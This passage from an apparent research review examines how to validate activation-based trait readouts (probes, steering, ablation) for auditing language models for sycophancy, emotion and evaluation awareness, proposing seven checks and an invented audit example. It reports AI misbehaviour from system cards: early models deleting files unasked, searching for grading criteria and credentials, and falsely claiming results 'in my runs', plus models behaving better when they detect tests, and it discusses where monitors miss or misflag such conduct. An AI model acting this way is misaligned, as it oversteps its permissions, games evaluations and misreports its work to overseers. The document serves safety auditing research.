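Aamir and Bin Adil tried this with their direction for giving in when a user objects to a correct answer. Before collecting data, they registered two requirements for a usable direction: an AUROC of at least 0.70 on questions left out when building it, and a better result than directions built from shuffled labels. Directions in three of eight models passed. The researchers then ablated the direction at every layer in two of those models and in one that had failed:

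| Model | AUROC | Rate of switching to a wrong answer | Change after ablation, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.632 | 24.0% | −2.1 (−5.9 to +2.1) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | 21.2% | +1.4 (−2.0 to +4.8) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | 17.8% | −4.8 (−8.3 to −1.2) |

Only the strongest direction had a clear effect. Removing it prevented about a quarter of the switches, so most of the behaviour must have other causes. Removing the direction in the smallest model had no detectable effect, even though that direction had scored well above its shuffled-label threshold of 0.580 and many studies would have reported it as a discovery.

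Aamir and Bin Adil conclude that the margin by which a direction clears the bar predicts whether the model uses it. Three ablations are weak evidence for this. The 2.7-point difference between the two Qwen results could easily be chance, since the intervals imply a standard error of about 2.7. The 6.2-point difference between Qwen2.5-7B and Llama, with a standard error of about 2.5, is less likely to be chance. They also planned an ablation in Qwen2.5-14B, which had passed at 0.720, but postponed it to limit spending. They did not test whether adding the direction makes a model give in more often.

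Details of the computation can distort effects this small. Aamir and Bin Adil had required 95% agreement between the judge's verdicts when they repeated a run in two 16-bit number formats instead of the 32-bit format, but the verdicts matched the originals in only 88.4% and 89.6% of episodes. Changes in opposite directions can cancel, so a change in about one verdict in ten doesn't imply a 10-point error in the rate. But comparing a steered model at one precision with an unsteered model at another could create or hide an effect of 4.8 points. Aamir and Bin Adil avoided this by running both sides of each comparison in 32-bit arithmetic with the same software.

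The code needed for ablation caused repetitive loops in Llama-3.1-8B. With this code, 13% of episodes ended in loops, compared with under 1% in ordinary runs. The loops were equally common whether or not the ablation was applied, so they shouldn't bias the comparison, but they make the result harder to apply to the model in normal use.

### Readouts that follow behaviour without causing it

Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, reports a case, concerning truth rather than a character trait, where readout and behaviour change together but ablation has little effect. When Ghosh told Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo models to answer as a European scholar living in 1500, the models called 41% to 89% of falsehoods from that period true, compared with 3% to 6% without the persona. The truth readouts also shifted toward "true", but removing the truth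 directions reduced the persona's effect on the answers by only 0% to 13%.

A second probe, placed where the model produces its answer, correlated with that answer at 0.82 to 0.94 but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. An auditor who saw only the correlations might well have assumed that the probe had found what determines the answer.

Ghosh is less certain about the mechanism than about the effect, and tested only linear probes. The model may hold the same information along other directions, so its answer could stay the same after one is removed. Role-play might also raise a probe's truth scores for every statement. *When role playing do models believe what they say* describes a control that compares statements on the same topic that are all false today but differ in whether the persona would have believed them.

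A readout can be valid without having a causal role. For example, a sycophancy score could reliably detect sycophantic replies even if removing its direction from the activations left those replies unchanged. However, the score may stop tracking the behaviour when the model is trained further or adopts a new persona. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that directions for the same trait, such as assertiveness, differ between personas, as do steering effects and probe performance. Successful steering on the default assistant is therefore weak evidence that a readout is valid for a model that has drifted away from that persona.

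A null result may also come from a faulty intervention. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026), researchers tried to steer a model toward a different answer during its written reasoning. Their setup failed a check they had specified in advance, so they drew no causal conclusion in either direction.

### What the steering actually changed

A steering test can also succeed for the wrong reason. Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine ways of building directions for risk-taking, grouped into four families by the material they used. They tested each direction on the two reward tasks mentioned earlier and on two questionnaires. The table gives the median effect in standard deviations of the effects of random directions, and only effects above 3.5 counted as success:

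| Source of the direction | Methods | Choices in tasks | Questionnaire answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions to take or avoid risk in the task | 2 | 6.2 | 6.9 and 33.4 |
| The model's own choices in the task | 2 | 42.1 | 1.8 |
| Descriptions of risk-taking people | 3 | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profiles | 2 | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Task instructions have two questionnaire values, one for a general personality questionnaire and one for a questionnaire about risky activities. For the other families, one median covers both questionnaires.

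The directions built from descriptions appear to represent risk-taking when tested only on questionnaires, but not when tested only on choices. The directions built from the model's own choices had the largest effect on behaviour, but only 7% of that effect carried over to the other task. They seem to represent a way of playing one game rather than a general willingness to take risks.

Only the directions derived from task instructions affected both choices and questionnaire answers, so they seem the best candidates for a general risk-taking direction. But one of those instructions told the model to "Flip as many cards as possible", so its direction might just make the model choose larger numbers. Kocielnik and colleagues built twelve directions for lexical and other surface shortcuts, including quantities, task wording, response format and agreement with questionnaire items. They subtracted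 these components from each steering vector and tested it again. The directions from task instructions kept 32% of their effect on choices, while those from the model's own choices kept 74%.

Most of the loss came from removing quantity cues, and the remaining task-instruction effect did not exceed the random-direction threshold at any strength tested. The test may be too strict. Players take more risk in that task by flipping more cards, so removing the idea of "more" could remove part of the intended behaviour along with the shortcut. The test could also be too lenient, because it can't remove shortcuts that nobody thought of.

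Comparing the direction with random ones would not have exposed the quantity cue, because a random direction doesn't consistently favour larger numbers. Such a comparison shows that a direction has a particular effect, but not that the effect works through the trait. The trait drift in the grocery example is a similar failure.

Steering with good controls can show that a direction affects the behaviour, which a high AUROC can't. Steering is most informative about a readout when both use the same vector, layer and type of text, but many studies steer at earlier layers than the ones other studies read from.

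An ablation test could check the scores more directly by comparing how much sycophancy falls on different prompts. Ablation removes more from an activation with a larger projection, so if a direction helps to cause sycophancy, ablating it should reduce sycophancy most on the prompts with the highest scores, provided the scores are measured from a suitable baseline. However, a direction for warmth could produce the same result. If a warm tone makes a model more likely to agree with users, steering with that direction would increase sycophancy, and ablating it would reduce sycophancy most in the warmest conversations. Its readout would still flag warm but candid replies as sycophantic. To find that error, the analyst has to score candid replies in both warm and cold tones.

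## Which checks to require before an audit

How much checking a readout needs depends on its use. If someone reads a reply before acting on its sycophancy score, a false alarm wastes a minute of reading. The same error is much more serious when the score itself goes into an audit as evidence about the model.

### How auditors use readouts now

Anthropic publishes a system card, a long account of capability and safety tests, with each major model. The *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes how researchers used persona vectors to investigate why early versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions while coding, such as deleting files nobody asked it to delete. They cut real transcripts just before such an action and had the model continue. Steering toward "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and act destructively less often.

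In unsteered transcripts, scores for these traits were lower just before destructive actions than at similar points where the model stopped to think. This is stronger corroboration than most trait studies offer, because the steering results and the scores concern the same behaviour in the same kind of text. The researchers tested many directions, so a few steering effects could be due to chance, but chance is less likely to produce agreement between the two tests. However, they were explaining behaviour they had already seen, which is an easier test for a score than predicting new behaviour.

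During training, Anthropic also monitored sparse autoencoder features for concepts such as deception and distress. It flagged a transcript if a feature's highest activation was in the 99th percentile of a calibration set. Claude then grouped the flagged transcripts and removed groups in which the model was only reading about the concept or writing fiction. People reviewed the most worrying groups. In one flagged transcript, the model searched the file system for the criteria that would be used to grade its work.

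Without the later steps, this procedure would produce many false alarms. Longer transcripts tend to have higher maximums, as the earlier calculation showed. Monitoring many features also increases false alarms. If 20 independent features each flag 1% of ordinary transcripts, about 18% of those transcripts (1 − 0.99²⁰) would get at least one flag.

Anthropic used emotion directions as part of its welfare assessment of Mythos Preview. It asked the model 450 questions about its own circumstances and read the emotion scores at the token before each reply. Rewording 90 questions positively lowered the sadness score by 0.007, whereas the gap between these questions and messages from distressed users was 0.043. Rewording is a useful check on the effect of wording, although a positive question might also change which emotion is appropriate in the reply.

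The emotion scores correlated only 0.18 to 0.46 with a judge model's ratings of the replies. Some disagreements occurred when the model described an emotion without expressing it. Anthropic treats agreement between scores, behaviour and self-reports as modest evidence, and warns that the scores reflect the emotions of any character in the text, not only the assistant's.

To detect evaluation awareness, the researchers built a difference-of-means direction from prompts with and without phrases such as "this is a test". They found it "somewhat noisy" and only weakly related to a second method, so they presented four cases that both methods flagged. Requiring agreement makes those examples more convincing, but it can't show how often the model recognises a test, because either method may miss cases.

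The second method was an early form of the natural language autoencoder described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026). One model turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. Auditors don't have to choose a trait or write wrappers in advance, but the descriptions sometimes contain false details.

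Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for other evidence. When an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". They then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language. No such record exists for evaluation awareness, so they made the prompts more realistic and found that the descriptions mentioned it less often.

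Later system cards use internal evidence in different ways. In June, Anthropic again applied emotion probes to interviews, this time with Claude Mythos 5, and steered the model against its representations of being graded. In July, Anthropic put its analysis of Claude Opus 5's internals in a section on the reliability of the whole assessment. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 does the same, and reports its analysis of internals as written descriptions instead of trait scores.

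The September procedure also reverses the order of April's training monitor. Behavioural monitoring first flags a transcript, and a Claude-based investigator then looks for differences between what the model wrote and the descriptions of its activations. Claude groups the findings and people review them. In one case, the model wrote that a new game strategy had won "in my runs", although it had no way to run code, and the descriptions referred to the result as fabricated. Reviewers have a reason to look at each flagged transcript, but the procedure can't find misconduct that behavioural monitoring missed.

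These cards describe one company's practice. Outside auditors can apply the same methods only if they have access to activations, which usually means auditing open-weight models. Zeng and colleagues audited such models for 53 traits, and they recommend treating their labels as a rough sorting of traits into three groups rather than as precise verdicts on individual traits.

### Seven checks

No agreed standard exists for validating a trait readout. The following proposal has one check for each main threat, with the cheapest first:

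| Check | Threat | Procedure | Failure | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and token | A lucky or misleading peak | Choose both on one set of texts, test on another and report every layer | The chosen layer misses a minimum set in advance, or only isolated layers reach it | Almost nothing, since one run gives every layer |
| Content-free baseline | Arbitrary differences separate the texts | Scramble the labels 200 times and test each direction on the same texts | The real direction doesn't beat 95% of the scrambled ones | Minutes, with stored activations |
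| Nuisance edits | Topic, register or length moves the score | Change one attribute at a time, and compare with placebo edits | The shift exceeds a limit set in advance | 110 to 770 drafts for 100 usable edits |
| Human labels | Readout and judge make the same errors | People rate 300 replies without seeing either score | The readout misses its minimum against the human ratings | 30 hours of rating |
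| Related traits | The score measures a neighbouring trait | Build readouts for close neighbours and compare all of them with human ratings | The readout correlates more with a neighbour's readout than with ratings of its own trait | 2,000 replies per neighbour, plus ratings |
| Several wrappers | The result depends on one wording | Have different people write wrappers, and report the result for each | The interval across wrappers includes no difference | 400 replies per wrapper pair |
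| Intervention | The model doesn't use the direction | Add and remove it, and do the same with content-free directions | Behaviour changes no more than with content-free directions | Up to 10 GPU-hours |

The reply counts come from the original recipe, which uses 2,000 replies for one direction, or 400 per wrapper pair. The rating time is based on three raters spending two minutes on each reply. The intervention figure is Zeng and colleagues' estimate for a full sweep of one trait in models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Testing only the layer that the audit reads would take less compute.

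Edits vary most in the effort they require. In Klein's study, two judges both accepted 93% of edits that changed the gender in a biography, but only 13% of one set of edits that changed the religious or sexual identity mentioned in a comment. Changing the warmth of a sycophantic reply without changing the sycophancy may be closer in difficulty to the identity edits. Filtering also misses some bad edits. Two further language models found a changed opinion, a changed fact or broken text in 12% to 22% of the accepted negation edits, so an auditor should read a sample of the accepted edits.

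An intervention test at one strength can also mislead. In Mythos Preview, Anthropic steered with a feature for unsafe and risky code during a task in which the model had searched for login credentials. Steering away from the feature made the model do the task by ordinary means. Steering toward it also reduced the searching, because the model identified the danger and refused. An auditor who expected strengthening the feature to increase misconduct would have wrongly concluded that it had no role. The test should cover several strengths in both directions, and someone should read the replies.

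If a readout fails a check and the analyst rebuilds the direction, the analyst repeats the earlier checks on new texts. Otherwise, the analyst can keep adjusting the direction until it passes by chance.

### Which uses need which checks

Every use of a trait readout needs a fixed layer and token and a content-free baseline, since both take very little work. A readout that only sends cases to human reviewers needs few other checks. The reviewer judges the reply, so it matters little if the reply was flagged for the wrong reason, and a false alarm only takes up reading time.

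A random sample of unflagged replies should go into the same queue, and reviewers shouldn't know which replies the readout flagged. If reviewers find sycophancy in 30% of the flagged replies and 10% of the unflagged ones, the readout is useful even if it partly measures warmth. The random sample also lets reviewers estimate how much sycophancy the readout misses. This works only if nobody treats an unflagged reply as cleared.

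An audit that reports the score itself as a measure of sycophancy also needs the nuisance edits, the human labels and the comparison with related traits, because nobody corrects the score's errors case by case. These three checks support the claim that the score measures sycophancy, which matters little when a person reads every flagged reply.

Comparing models requires several wrappers as well. Noël recommends reporting every wrapper's score and crossing the framings on both sides of the contrast. A reliability of 0.80 could require the nine wrappers mentioned earlier, or about 184 based on the variance estimates for Qwen2.5. Few auditors will write 184, but they can start with eight or ten, report the interval across them and leave the ranking open if that interval is too wide. The edits and human labels also have to cover each model, because warmth may change the score in one model but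 not in another.

Certifying that a trait is absent is the hardest use, because a low score may only mean that the readout missed it. Suppose the auditor scores n replies, people review every flagged one and none turns out to be sycophantic. If the readout flags a share q of sycophantic replies, the true rate could still be as high as about

$$p_{\max} \approx \frac{3}{n\,q}$$

with 95% confidence. For 10,000 replies and a readout that catches a quarter of the cases, the limit is 0.12%. But q comes from the kinds of sycophancy in the validation set. If the model flatters in a subtler way that the readout catches only 2% of the time, the limit is 1.5%, more than ten times as high, and the auditor has no way to know this from the scores.

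Before claiming that a model lacks a trait, auditors need to test the readout on cases created by people who didn't build it, such as a copy of the model trained to be sycophantic in a way the readout's builders haven't seen. They should run the intervention test on that copy too. If removing the direction leaves most of the copy's sycophancy in place, the behaviour has causes that the readout doesn't measure.

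Failing to find a direction for a trait does not prove that the model has none. When the usual method failed to find one for evil in gpt-oss-20b, Zeng and colleagues took the direction from a fine-tuned copy and added it to the original model. The original model then showed the trait, although its written reasoning still contained some refusals.

The model may also behave well only because it detects that it is being tested. Anthropic addressed this by repeating alignment tests while steering against representations of evaluation awareness. This is a sensible check to run before claiming that a trait is absent.

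### An invented sycophancy audit

Suppose a company has updated its customer-service assistant and wants to state that version 2 is less sycophantic than version 1. All the numbers in this example are invented. The company's readout uses one wrapper pair, and at the best of 40 layers it separates replies that a judge model calls sycophantic from other replies with an AUROC of 0.91. The auditor sets the limits in advance and gets these results:

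| Check | Result | What the company may still claim |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed layer and token | AUROC 0.88 on new texts at layer 24, and above 0.84 at layers 18 to 30 | The score separates the judge's two groups |
| Content-free baseline | 95% of scrambled directions score below 0.72 | The labels add real information |
| Nuisance edits | Topic 0.07, length 0.10, warmth 0.45, placebo 0.03; limit 0.20 | Nothing about sycophancy until the company rebuilds the direction |
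| Edits after rebuilding | Warmth 0.15, AUROC 0.84 | The score separates the judge's groups with limited influence from tone |
| Human labels | AUROC 0.76 (95% interval 0.70 to 0.82); minimum 0.65 | The score moderately agrees with people |
| Related traits | Correlation of 0.55 with human sycophancy ratings, 0.41 with a politeness readout and 0.66 with an encouragement readout | High-scoring replies tend to be sycophantic or strongly encouraging |
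| Eight wrappers | Version 2 lower by 0.20 standard deviations (interval −0.49 to +0.09) | Nothing about which version is more sycophantic |
| Intervention | Removing the direction cuts sycophancy from 30% to 24%; content-free directions cut it to 29% | The direction contributes to the behaviour, but most of it has other causes |

The values for edits show the shift in score as a fraction of the gap between sycophantic and candid replies. With the original direction, rewriting a candid reply in a warmer tone moved its score almost halfway to the sycophantic group. The company fixes this by adding warm, candid replies and cold, sycophantic ones to the contrast set, and the new direction passes the first two checks again on fresh texts. Its lower AUROC is no reason to prefer the old direction, since some of the old separation came from tone.

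The AUROC falls again with human labels, from 0.84 to 0.76, which suggests that the readout makes some of the same errors as the judge. The readout then fails the comparison with related traits, because it agrees more with the encouragement readout than with people's ratings of sycophancy. This could rule it out for a tutoring assistant, which is meant to encourage students.

The company's original claim fails the wrapper check. The difference between the versions has a standard deviation of 0.35 across the eight wrappers, so the standard error of the mean difference is 0.35/√8, or about 0.12. This readout can't establish that version 2 is less sycophantic, though it may well be.

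The readout is still good enough for a review queue. An AUROC of 0.76 corresponds to a gap of about one standard deviation between the groups, if both are normally distributed with equal spread. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 replies are sycophantic and the threshold flags 5% of the others. It then flags about 26% of the sycophantic ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic | 260 | 740 |
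| Not sycophantic | 450 | 8,550 |

Reviewers who read the 710 flagged replies would find 260 sycophantic ones, compared with about 71 in a random sample of that size. But the readout misses another 740 sycophantic replies, so the company can't call the unflagged replies free of sycophancy. It can claim only that the readout is a better way to choose which replies to read than random sampling, and can no longer claim to compare the two models.

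### Objections to the checks

Applying every check to the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues studied would take about 530 GPU-hours for the sweeps and 1,590 hours of human rating. A large developer could afford this, but most outside auditors could not. Running the less expensive checks first reduces the rating work, because a readout that can't beat scrambled labels doesn't have to be rated by people. Noël ran ten small models on a single 17 GB graphics card, so varying the wrappers need not be expensive when the readout comes from prompts rather than replies the model has to write.

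In many cases it is better to drop the readout than to do the work it requires. If people read 300 randomly chosen replies and find no sycophancy, the rate in similar replies is probably below 1%, and they don't have to choose a direction, layer or wrapper to reach this conclusion. A readout is worth the work when there are too many replies to read, when the behaviour is rare or when the warning has to come before the model replies.

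A more serious objection is that the edits cover only nuisances somebody thought of. The lie-detection probe for Gemma 4 31B passed its confounder tests and still failed elsewhere. Someone outside the project should choose some of the edits after the company has fixed the direction. Auditors should also read the highest-scoring candid replies and the lowest-scoring sycophantic ones, and look for something each group has in common. Anthropic's review of flagged groups partly did this, and found that reading and fiction caused false alarms. Each such source can become a new edit, though the list will never be complete.

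The limits in the example may also seem arbitrary, and some of them are. There is no general reason to require an AUROC of 0.65 instead of 0.70. The limit on nuisance shifts can come from the decision, however. If κ is the shift from an edit as a fraction of the gap between sycophantic and candid replies, and the effects add up, the change in the average score between two sets of replies is

$$\frac{\Delta \bar s}{\text{gap}} = \Delta p_{\text{trait}} + \kappa\,\Delta p_{\text{nuisance}}$$

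where each Δp is the change in the share of replies with that attribute. If the share of warm replies rises from 30% to 50% and κ is 0.45, the score rises as much as if sycophancy had increased by 9 percentage points. With a κ of 0.15, the false increase is 3 points. An auditor who can accept an error of 4 points and expects tone to change by up to 20 would set the limit at 0.04/0.20 = 0.20, the value in the example. Where no such calculation is possible, the auditor can report whether moderately stricter and looser limits would change the verdict.

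The last objection is that companies and regulators will treat a completed list as proof of validity. A pass or fail label makes it easy to overlook Klein's point that passing doesn't establish validity. Developers also have an incentive to try many directions and publish the one that passes. Auditors can reduce this risk by keeping some test texts secret and requiring developers to disclose every version they tried. Instead of a pass mark, auditors should publish the permitted claim, and the model version and type of text it applies to.

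That claim should also expire when the model is trained further. When Anthropic compared versions of Mythos Preview from different points in post-training, the causal effects of individual features often changed. A new round of training should therefore require repeating at least the human labeling and the nuisance edits, and also the intervention test if the claim depends on it.
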